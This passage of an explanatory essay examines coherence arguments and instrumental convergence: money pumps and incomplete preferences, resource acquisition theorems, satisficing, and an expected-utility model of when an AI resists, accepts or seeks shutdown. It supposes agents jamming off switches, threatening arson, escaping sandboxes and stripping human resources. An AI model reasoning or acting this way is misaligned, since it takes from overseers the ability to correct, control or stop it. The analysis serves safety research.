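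We could insist that the sunburn and the date don't count. Ngo objects that we would then be judging the agent by which differences humans find important, and no theorem requires a machine to share our opinion. A rule that only states count would also exclude some reasonable goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. There may be no single state of the world that shows whether you succeeded, because people can lose or forge the records. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song doesn't get what they want by playing only the last note and falsely believing they played the rest.

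Utility functions over histories are therefore too permissive to predict behaviour, while utility functions over simplified states leave out things that people want. Ngo has since lost confidence in the two formal definitions he used in this argument, though he still broadly agrees with it. He would rather ask directly whether a machine is goal-directed than use formal coherence to predict its behaviour, even though that question is more subjective.

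### Agents that decline to compare

Even if we agree on which differences count, an agent that avoids dominated strategies may not have to be an expected utility maximiser. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley checks the "coherence theorems" that people often cite as proof that it must be, and finds that none of them proves this.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, connects expected utility to four axioms and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does involve them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley also argues that Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity in his derivation, which appears in the paper behind his 2007 lecture.

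The most important gap is completeness, because an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two pots containing $10 each, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may well still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because unequal utilities imply a preference, and equal utilities imply an indifference that any small improvement to one option would break.

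One money pump exploits such gaps. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. Someone offers you the album in exchange for both, and you might accept, since you don't prefer what you have. You might then swap the album for the egg alone. You would have lost a dollar for nothing, even though you never chose anything you liked less than the alternative.

Unlike the diner, you didn't have to accept. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. You turned down the egg with a dollar, so you now refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley proves that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness, even though the agent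 is not an expected utility maximiser. Researchers have since trained agents with incomplete preferences to disregard how long they run.

Shah replied in the discussion that some coherence theorems do exist, and gave a short one. Suppose that for any two possible worlds, an agent will name the amount it would pay to move from the first to the second, with a negative amount meaning that it would have to be paid to move. Suppose also that no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to return to the first. For instance, if it would pay $3 and then $2, it must demand at least $5 to return.

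Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cycles. An agent that names a price for every move has no preferential gaps, so the theorem assumes completeness and can't be used to argue for it. The two largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about how misleading the usual phrase "coherence theorems" is. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and then proves it false.

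### How strong is the pressure?

An exploitable weakness in a machine may not be worth repairing. Companies, for example, compete in a ruthless environment, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Bales imagines a board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Presumably either these cycles do little harm in practice or voting has advantages that make up for them.

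How much a machine benefits from consistent preferences depends on whether anyone is likely to exploit inconsistent ones. An exploiter must know about the machine's cyclic preferences and have the right goods to trade. People usually exploit one another through lies, threats or superior knowledge, and maximising expected utility does not protect against these. A machine might gain more from learning about the stock market than from making its preferences consistent.

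Consistency also has drawbacks. Comparing every option across a detailed model of the world takes an impossible amount of computation, although approximations may be feasible. A machine with cyclic preferences also may not want to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it builds a successor that prefers A to C, the successor will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original machine prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying for a worse outcome.

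Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects some pressure towards immunity, particularly in situations a machine meets often or in which exploitation is a serious risk. He finds the escape from money pumps for completeness less convincing than Thornley does, and suspects that these money pumps work if the aim is only to model how a machine behaves. He is more doubtful about the argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss.

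Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on coherence, thinks Shah's argument shows less than people take it to. It shows that an expected utility maximiser could behave in any way, but some behaviour may still be much more likely. An observer who can invent a utility function for a machine also hasn't shown that the machine is free of internal conflict. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually.

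In Grace's more realistic example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a dollar off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 instead of $5 for a membership with extra classes its user can't attend. The program may value talking to salespeople, in which case its behaviour is consistent. But if it only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two, and its behaviour will change as a result.

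Grace expects such repairs to leave most of a machine's preferences roughly unchanged. If a machine sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is very unlikely to start valuing dolphin rides or one exact sequence of twitches. Once it stops working against itself, it will pursue red balls more effectively. Grace therefore suspects that pressure towards consistency is also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

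This is a good answer to the claim that consistency has no effect on behaviour. It is less helpful for predicting whether a machine will resist shutdown, because that depends on the preferences it starts with. A robot that wants to win at chess and to obey its operator might weigh these goals differently on different days. Removing the inconsistency could leave it with fixed weights that lead it to resist shutdown, or with ones that lead it to accept. If it already cared much more about obedience, the change could make it more reliably obedient.

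### Caring about outcomes

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers a separate defence. It accepts that everything maximises some utility function, but argues that if it is useful for you to model something this way, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. To write down the twitching robot's utility function, you must already know how it will twitch, so the function doesn't help you predict anything. By contrast, knowing that a robot is trying to win at chess helps you predict its moves in positions neither of you has seen.

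Many people also expect training to produce agents that care about the state of the world. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and designers usually reward results. Policies that go round in circles tend to earn less, so training should remove them, along with any strange preference for histories that contain circles. This argument is reasonable, but its premise that designers reward results comes from how people train machines, not from expected utility theory. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that AI will be goal-directed, and denies only that coherence theorems provide them.

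A forum post uses a financial trading example to test whether a useful agent must care only about results. One program, the profit-seeker, has a utility that depends only on how much money it makes. A second program gets utility 1 for doing whatever the profit-seeker would do in its situation and 0 for doing anything else. The second program makes the same trades and the same amount of money, but its utility depends on its own actions rather than on profit.

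We can then change what the second program values. If the profit-seeker would make a legal trade, the program still gets utility 1 for copying it. If the trade would be illegal, the program gets utility 1 for making no trade and 0 for anything else. Suppose the profit-seeker would earn £10 million in a year, including £1 million from illegal trades. If skipping those trades doesn't affect the others, the second program earns £9 million. It is still an expected utility maximiser, so nobody can exploit it with a money pump. It also remains competitive while following a rule about its own conduct.

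This disproves the claim that a useful agent must have preferences only about the state of the world. But the second program may still resist being switched off. If the profit-seeker would protect itself by legally renting backup servers, the second program will too, unless its utility function also excludes that. The problem with counting twitches also returns if the program adds up its points over time, because it could lose one point by blocking the switch and then gain thousands by continuing to trade. To prevent this, its designers could assign utility to the whole history, as in the proof, or make it consider only the current step.

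One way to build such a program is to train the profit-seeker first and then train another program to imitate its acceptable actions, which might roughly double the cost of training. An extremely capable profit-seeker could do serious damage before the imitator was finished. Judging actions is also slower than counting money, because a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, while a trader's profits are available every day. A training method called MONA avoids making a separate profit-seeker. It rewards an agent for the result of its current step and for an overseer's opinion of the action, instead of for all the reward it expects to collect later.

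## When a utility maximiser economises and acquires resources

A trading program must divide limited memory among tasks such as forecasting prices and checking whether trades are legal. If we know how much each task adds to the program's expected utility, we can work out how it should divide the memory. Omohundro (2007) derived a rule for this in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* and called it the resource balance principle. The rule is the most rigorous part of his case for the drives, but it covers only how an agent uses the resources it already has, not whether it will try to get more.

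### Dividing a fixed stock

Omohundro begins with a single program, such as one that sorts a list or factors a polynomial. Programmers can usually make such a program faster by making it longer. For example, they can write separate code for different cases, or store answers that come up often. In the extreme case, the program just looks up every answer in an enormous table. Each additional increase in space generally saves less time than the last.

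Now suppose a sorting program and a theorem prover share a fixed amount of space, and the agent wants to minimise their total running time. If a little more space would speed up the sorter more than the prover, the agent should move some space from the prover to the sorter. It should stop when a little more space would speed up both by the same amount. Omohundro compares this to a piston between two gases, which settles where the pressures are equal.

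Suppose the trading program has 20 units of memory. Giving *a* units to forecasting produces 4√*a* units of utility, and giving *b* units to legal checks produces 2√*b*. Extra memory then adds utility at a rate of 2/√*a* per unit in forecasting and 1/√*b* per unit in legal checks. These rates are equal when *a* is four times *b*, so the best split is 16 units for forecasting and 4 for legal checks.

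| Forecasting | Legal checks | Total utility | Value of a little more for forecasting | Value of a little more for legal checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18.97 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 4 | 20.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 1 | 19.44 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Omohundro applies the same reasoning to processors, the relative sizes of an animal's heart and lungs, which mathematical theorems to remember, and how long to think before acting. An agent could think about a decision, then about how long to think about it, and so on, but at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further.

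The rule depends on diminishing returns and on a resource that can be divided finely enough. If the two tasks instead produced a² and b², an equal split would still make the marginal gains equal, but it would be the worst split possible, producing 200, while putting all 20 units into either task would produce 400. If the tasks produced 3a and b, the best choice would be to put all 20 units into forecasting, and the marginal gains would never be equal.

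Three further assumptions concern what the agent values. First, the resource must be scarce. If each task needs only 5 units and gains nothing from more, the program has 10 units left over and loses nothing by wasting them. Second, the resource must be useful. An agent whose utility depends only on whether a coin landed heads yesterday has no reason to prefer one division of its memory to another. Third, the agent must care how the resource is used only because of the results. Suppose the trading program loses 2 units of utility whenever its tasks get different amounts. The 16–4 split then scores 18, so the program divides its memory equally and scores 18.97.

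Omohundro could reply that the program that prefers equal shares is still efficient by its own standards. He expects machines to make every joule and every atom count towards expected utility, and this one does. But in that sense any expected utility maximiser is efficient almost by definition, including one that gets utility from burning fuel and burns all it has. So we can't infer from this kind of efficiency that a machine will save electricity.

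### What another unit is worth

When the program divides 20 units of memory in the best way, a little more memory adds about 0.5 utility per unit, whichever task gets it. The program would give up at most that much utility to get it. With 80 units, the best division gives a total utility of 40, and a little more memory adds only about 0.25 per unit. If each unit takes 0.1 utility to acquire, the program should keep adding memory until it has 500 units. If acquiring memory takes no utility, it should never stop.

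A utility maximiser weighs the benefit of a resource against every downside of getting it, such as the time, the risk and any dislike it has of taking things. Omohundro tends to treat these downsides as small. In his 2008 talk, he says that an agent doesn't automatically care whom it hurts to get resources. He also expects agents to hurry, because acquiring resources early lets them use the resources for longer and keep them from rivals.

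Even an agent that acquires resources as fast as it can may have to wait before using them, and some agents are too impatient for that. Economists represent impatience with a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the present value of one unit of reward received one step later. Suppose a robot can get 10 units of utility now, or spend ten steps building solar panels and then get 50. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later reward is worth about 30 now, so the robot builds the panels. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth only about 5, so the robot takes the 10 units now.

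### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) try to turn the argument for acquisition into theorems. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their model divides a universe into regions. At each step, the agent acts in every region and decides how to share its resources among them. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Regions affect one another only through a shared pool of resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

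The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. The plan may use only resources that the agent's other plans leave idle.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and the region offers a "cheap lunch" compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy includes an action that extracts resources from the region. This shows only that taking the resources doesn't harm the agent's goal, and an equally good strategy may leave the region alone.

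A stronger result applies when the extra resources are useful elsewhere. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in this region, and can score at most 100 in the other regions without resources from it, but 130 with the resources from a cheap lunch here. Then every best strategy extracts something from the region, because a strategy that extracts nothing scores at most 100.

The result also extends to agents that care a little about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ by 20 units of utility, the agent still extracts resources, because it gains 30 elsewhere and can't lose more than 20 here. If they differ by 40, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave the region alone if extraction would do more than 30 units of damage.

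Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They overstate the results when they write that agents "will tend to seize all available resources". The theorems guarantee only at least one action that yields new resources, which could be as mild as putting up a single solar panel.

The evidence for complete stripping comes from an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region weighted by how much the agent cares about it.

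Suppose the agent doesn't value a region with four cells, but does value a region that contains four 0s. It burns all four cells and uses the energy to turn the 0s into 1s. In general, if the regions it values contain enough 0s, it burns every cell in the region it doesn't value, or all but one. If two unburned cells remained, it could do better by burning another.

The agent also disrupts regions that it values. If such a region contains two 0s, the agent burns one and uses the energy to turn the other into a 1. Inhabitants who liked their particular mixture of 0s and 1s would lose it whether or not the agent cared about the region.

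### Would it leave people alone?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful machine would have no reason to leave useful resources on Earth just because space contains far more energy. They are replying to some people's expectation that such machines would ignore humanity for that reason. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre also holds around 100 million joules in plants and other living things. An agent that is indifferent to people would decide whether to take this energy by weighing what it would gain against what it would have to give up.

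People might resist an agent that tries to take their resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade with humans as long as trade brings in more resources than force. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers machines that could plausibly defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. Such machines are less likely to win a conflict and also have less reason to start one. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 units of utility, a failed one is worth nothing and peaceful trade is worth 60. The machine attacks only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. If trade is worth 95, that chance must be above 95 per cent.

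The model also assumes that having more resources never hurts, because the agent can leave them unused. This is reasonable for a program with spare memory, but less so for a robot whose owners would switch it off if they noticed it stockpiling batteries. An agent that expects this reaction may do better by gathering fewer batteries or by hiding them.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the model does little to support the prediction that AI will disempower humanity. He thinks we already knew that agents that care nothing for us wouldn't treat us very well. For agents that do care about us, the model shows that they will sometimes take resources from one place to use in another, as a water company does when it pipes water from a valley to a city. Concluding that such agents would disempower humanity again requires a further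 argument.

This seems right about the theorems but is less convincing as a reply to the Bit Universe, where the agent does take nearly everything. Thorstad therefore also asks why designers would build such an agent. The weights on regions come from outside the model, and designers could give the human region a large weight. The agent would then have reason to move resources into that region.

A large weight wouldn't be enough, though. In the Bit Universe, it makes the agent work harder to fill the human region with 1s, which may not be what the humans want. Designers would also have to get the agent to value the right things about the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely by default, because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad points out that they don't argue for this in any detail, and their theorems don't establish it.

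Thorstad also suggests several ways to make an agent less willing to sacrifice one region for another, such as capping its utility. How well a cap works depends on whether the agent values the region. Suppose everything outside the human region can contribute between 0 and 1 unit of utility. An agent indifferent to humans would still strip their region to raise that contribution from 0.998 to 0.999. But if ruining the human region would lower the agent's utility by 2 units, no gain elsewhere could make up for the loss.

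Another suggestion is to have the agent estimate the probability that humans would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability. An act worth 1,000 with a 5 per cent chance of passing this test would count as 50, so the agent would prefer a harmless act worth 80. But an act worth 100,000 with the same 5 per cent chance would count as 5,000, and the agent would choose it over the harmless one. Thorstad also considers squaring the probability, which would reduce the 5,000 to 250, still more than 80. He also considers ignoring any act whose probability of passing is below some threshold. A threshold above 5 per cent would exclude this act however much it was worth. All three versions require the agent to estimate human judgements accurately.

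The theorems don't require crude preferences. Thorstad finds it odd to imagine a machine clever enough to overpower humanity but with preferences as crude as counting 1s, but an agent could have subtle values about every other region and still strip resources from the one it didn't value. Thorstad is right that the model leaves open whether anyone will build a machine that is indifferent to people. That depends on design and training.

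A more basic limitation is that utility in the model depends only on how regions end up, so the agent is indifferent to theft, like the robot that only counts its trophies. Thorstad's version adds up utility over every time step, but that utility still depends on the states of regions and not on the agent's actions. An agent with preferences over histories could lose utility each time it took something that wasn't its own, so it might leave a region untouched even if it didn't care about the region's final state.

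### Goals that can be fully met

Giving a machine a limited task may not stop it from acquiring resources endlessly, as Bostrom illustrates with an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same point with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines the broom as a program that gets utility 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so filling a second cauldron would add no utility.

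The broom might still keep fetching water when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full. Its expected utility is then 0.999, and it can raise this slightly by guarding against a leak or by adding water in case "full" means a slightly higher level. Soares concludes that the broom will always use spare resources to raise the probability that the cauldron is full.

The word "spare" matters because the broom can gain at most 0.001 in expected utility from all its further actions. Suppose it can build sensors to check the cauldron and correct any problem, and each new sensor halves the remaining chance of failure. The first adds 0.0005, the next 0.00025, and so on. How many it builds depends on how much utility it loses by building each one.

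| Utility lost per sensor | Sensors built |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 0.000001 | 9 |
| 0.0002 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0 |

A tiny downside can therefore be enough to stop the broom from acquiring more resources. Designers could add one deliberately, as a penalty on resources, but one might also arise from the broom's circumstances. If gathering material for sensors carries a one in 500 chance of knocking over a full cauldron beyond repair, the broom loses about 0.002 in expected utility by trying and can't gain more than 0.001. It should stay where it is unless it can find a safer source.

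A small penalty won't stop a broom from building more brooms if it is far from certain of success. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of filling the cauldron alone, but 300 extra brooms would raise this to 90 per cent. If it loses 0.001 for each extra broom, it gains 0.4 and loses 0.3, so it builds them. The penalty also has to be large compared with the value of the task. If a full cauldron were worth 1,000 units of utility instead of 1, a broom that was 99.9 per cent sure of success and lost 0.0002 per sensor would build twelve sensors instead of two.

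The penalty's effect also depends on what it applies to. If the broom loses 0.0002 once, for deciding to gather resources, it may build a single machine that copies itself and gathers everything else. To prevent this, the penalty would have to apply to everything the copies collected. Penalising only what the broom itself owns would not help either, since a separate machine could own the sensors.

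Another approach is to have the machine accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Such a machine isn't an expected utility maximiser, because it may pass over a better plan. It may still choose a drastic plan, because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out, building a powerful second agent to do the job would also be good enough.

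Most agents will presumably have more than one goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this makes an agent harder to satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, compares a person's need for oxygen, which is easily met, with a wish to make the world better, which may never be. Someone with both always has a use for more resources. An AI might likewise meet nearly all its goals with one nuclear power station and still want the rest of the universe for its one remaining goal.

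A utility maximiser with an unsatisfied goal will keep acquiring resources if it adds up the value of its goals and loses nothing by acquiring more. But a single preference can stop it from taking some resources. Suppose the unsatisfied goal gains 0.001 for each extra unit of energy, and the agent loses 0.002 for each unit it takes from a place where people live. It will leave those places alone, however much energy they hold, because it would lose twice as much as it gained from each unit. It will still take energy from anywhere else where it loses less than 0.001 per unit.

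### Economising without acquiring, and the reverse

An expected utility maximiser has a reason to economise on a resource when it has less than it can use, having more would raise its expected utility, and it places no separate value on how it uses the resource. It has a reason to acquire more when the expected utility it would gain from an additional amount is greater than what it would lose by getting it. Either condition can hold without the other.

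A space probe with one battery and no way to recharge it will ration its power but can't get any more. The LessWrong Wiki gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would even turn down a second battery. By contrast, a machine that gets utility from the size of a bonfire will collect all the wood it can find, as long as the bigger fire is worth the trip, and then burn it all.

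## When a utility maximiser resists, accepts, seeks or ignores shutdown

An agent can decide whether to protect its off switch in the same way it decides whether to acquire more memory, by comparing what it would gain with what it would give up. Let p be the chance that someone shuts it down if it does nothing, and q the lower chance if it interferes. Interfering costs the agent c units of utility whatever happens afterwards. Its expected utility is then:

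- if it does nothing: (1 − p) × value of running + p × value of being off
- if it interferes: (1 − q) × value of running + q × value of being off − c

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the agent gains by interfering only if

(p − q) × (value of running − value of being off) > c.

Suppose a greenhouse robot gets utility 1 if the tomatoes survive the week and 0 if they die. They survive with probability 0.9 if the robot keeps running and 0.1 if it is off. The owner will switch the robot off with probability 0.5, but the robot can reduce this to zero by jamming the switch. Jamming the switch raises its expected utility by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the robot will do it if its other effects lower expected utility by less than 0.4. A method that only reduces the probability of shutdown to 0.3 raises expected utility by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, before subtracting any such losses.

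If being off has a higher value than staying on, the same calculation shows how much the agent would give up to make shutdown more likely. If the two values are equal, the agent would give up nothing to make shutdown more or less likely.

| Situation | Tomatoes survive if it runs | Tomatoes survive if it is off | Reduction in chance of shutdown | Most it would give up to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
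| Original case | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The switch is out of reach | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| An equally good robot would take over | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A better robot would take over | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last case, the robot would pay up to 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 to make its shutdown certain.

### Nothing it can do about the switch

An agent that can't change the chance of shutdown has no reason to try. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) represents this in diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. The agent can benefit from controlling the off switch only if one chain of arrows leads from its decision to the switch and another leads from the switch to something in its utility function.

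There is no incentive if either chain is missing. If both are present, an incentive is possible but not guaranteed. For any diagram with a single decision and both chains, *Agent Incentives* (2021) constructs a model in which the incentive exists, by making each variable along the chains copy the one before it. Other models with the same diagram have no incentive, for example because the robot's switch affects the tomatoes in two ways that exactly cancel out.

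An agent that makes many decisions may be able to create a way to influence its shutdown switch that it didn't have at first. For example, a robot cannot affect a switch in a locked building until it learns to telephone the caretaker.

Whether a utility maximiser resists shutdown depends on the probabilities it believes. A robot that has never heard of its off switch won't protect it, and neither will one that wrongly believes the switch is out of reach. Designers who rely on such a mistake need the robot to keep making it, however much else it learns.

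### Nothing at stake

An agent gains nothing by staying on if its utility function gives every outcome the same value. The same is true if its utility depends only on the past, which it can't change, or if shutdown would hand its work to a successor that is just as good by the agent's own standards.

A small difference is enough to break this equality, though. If the replacement robot would keep the tomatoes alive with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9, jamming the switch raises the first robot's expected utility by 0.005. That gain is tiny, but the robot will jam the switch if doing so has no drawbacks.

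A small difference of this kind often remains after a task is finished. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, keeps working to make sure it has succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this "entrenchment". They suggest that a goal with a deadline may avoid it, because nothing the agent does after the deadline can help meet the goal. But an agent that is unsure of the date might still carry on.

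Impatience can also remove the incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent gets one unit of reward per step, and shutdown would take effect from the next step. With a discount factor of 0, the later rewards are worth nothing to it now, so it wouldn't give up anything to keep them. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9, so the agent would give up as much as 9 units now to prevent an otherwise certain shutdown. With 0.99, it would give up as much as 99. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves a more general result about patience. But an agent with a discount factor of 0 also has no reason to do anything that is only rewarded later, such as watering tomatoes that will ripen next month.

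### Better off switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Owners would get work out of such a machine by blocking access to its off button until it had done what they asked, for example by keeping the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the machine unexpectedly learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off, whereas a machine with another goal might use the same ability against people.

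They see two other advantages. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could ask for the machine's use of computing power to fall below some level, and could reward it in training for pressing a button. Entrenchment should also be less of a problem, because a machine that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded, and one that is still thinking can be sure, by Descartes's argument, that it still exists.

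According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an agent that shuts down as soon as possible is fairly safe but not very useful. Putting obstacles between the agent and shutdown, such as work it must finish first, is supposed to make it useful, but also gives it a reason to look for a way around them. A machine asked to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones until its owner turned it off. Suppose instead that finishing its work gives it a 90 per cent chance of shutdown, while threatening to burn down the building gives it a 99 per cent chance. If being off is all it values, it will make the threat, and it may start a fire if that works better still. People normally switch off a dangerous machine, but doing so would reward this one.

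Goldstein and Robinson reply that owners could learn from such failures and improve the obstacles. Owners could also respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the machine's computing power until it can do almost nothing, so that misbehaving serves its goal less well than working. Goldstein and Robinson think critics would have to show that no suitable set of obstacles exists. Their reply is reasonable when the failure is a disturbing picture, which the owner can delete before starting again, but much weaker when a machine's first attempt to get its owners' attention could kill people.

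A machine can also acquire a slightly different goal from the one its designers intended. If it values pressing the button rather than being off, it may disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. If it regards every copy of itself as part of itself, it may try to destroy them all, and perhaps much else to make sure no copy survives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a machine that comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. Such a machine might try to stay on so that it can keep taking those steps.

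A shutdown-seeking machine might build other machines to do its work, and those machines might not seek shutdown themselves. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to give them a shutdown goal too, since it, like its designers, would have reason to avoid creating something it can't control. But that reason covers only what the new machines do before it shuts down, because it will have achieved its goal even if they become dangerous a week later.

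*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a version in which the machine's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work. The machine runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that a machine with any worrying ability could escape it and reach a shutdown button. Designers worried about unrestricted internet access, for instance, could set up a website that shuts the machine down when it visits. Those worried about manipulation could let the machine reach the button by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating the people it talks to.

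If an expected utility maximiser is to value shutdown more than work, its utility function must specify how much more. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 units and a day's work is worth 1. If a day spent trying to escape has a 2 per cent chance of letting the machine shut down, that day is worth 2 units, so the machine won't work. If the chance falls to 0.1 per cent after the first hour, another day of trying is worth only 0.1 units, so the machine works instead. Conitzer thinks designers could make the chance fall this way, ideally with puzzles that a machine either solves immediately or never solves. A machine that took years to escape could shut down after people had come to depend on it.

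Conitzer also sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a machine that can escape, but isn't yet dangerous, before they try anything stronger.
- That machine immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger machines.

The conclusion that nobody builds a dangerous machine follows easily from the assumptions, but it depends almost entirely on them, and Conitzer says they are strong. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to make the inner sandbox a bit stronger.

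A machine with an ordinary goal may also come to prefer shutdown when it learns something new. Thorstad argues that a person's request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. Suppose the greenhouse robot assigns utility −20 to poisoning the owner's family, and after the request it believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its pesticide will poison them. The expected utility of running falls to 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.19, well below the 0.1 it gets from being off, so it now seeks shutdown. The robot must care about the family and believe that the owner knows something it doesn't for the request to have this effect.

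### When resisting is too expensive

Even a robot that would much rather keep running will accept shutdown if resisting would harm its goal too much. Suppose jamming the switch guarantees that the robot stays on, but takes so long that it halves the tomatoes' chance of survival, from 0.9 to 0.45. If the robot leaves the switch alone, their chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it doesn't jam the switch.

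Resisting can also make shutdown more likely. If the owner has a 60 per cent chance of catching the robot jamming the switch, and would certainly shut it down if that happened, jamming raises the chance of shutdown from 50 to 60 per cent. The robot would then leave the switch alone even if jamming it took no effort.

An agent can lose utility by resisting shutdown because its utility function itself counts against defying people. Thorstad compares an AI to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running when nobody has asked it to stop, but prefer to comply when someone has. Whether it complies still depends on how much utility it would lose by defying the request and how much it would gain, as it did for the chess robot that lost 50 units for defying its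 operator.

### How AIXI values its own death

The shutdown inequality requires a value for being off, but a formal model of an agent may not specify one. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, is an example. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, initially giving simpler ones more weight. It updates these weights as it observes the world and chooses actions that maximise its expected total discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it is useful for reasoning about very capable agents.

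Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing observations, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. It might assign 0.7 to seeing a green light and 0.2 to a red one, with 0.1 missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, because an agent that never receives another observation never acts again. They prove that AIXI behaves as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step.

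They prove a strange consequence of this for a version of AIXI that already knows its environment. If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it, provided it has an alternative worth more than 0. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore turn an agent that protects itself into one that tries to die.

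This seems to conflict with the rule that adding the same number to every utility doesn't change an agent's choices. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 0.6 units of reward at every step until it is shut down. If it is never shut down, its discounted rewards add up to 6 units.

| Rewards | Value of living | Value of dying now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | Live |
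| Subtract 1 at each step while alive | −4 | 0 | Die |
| Subtract 1 at each step, alive or dead | −4 | −10 | Live |

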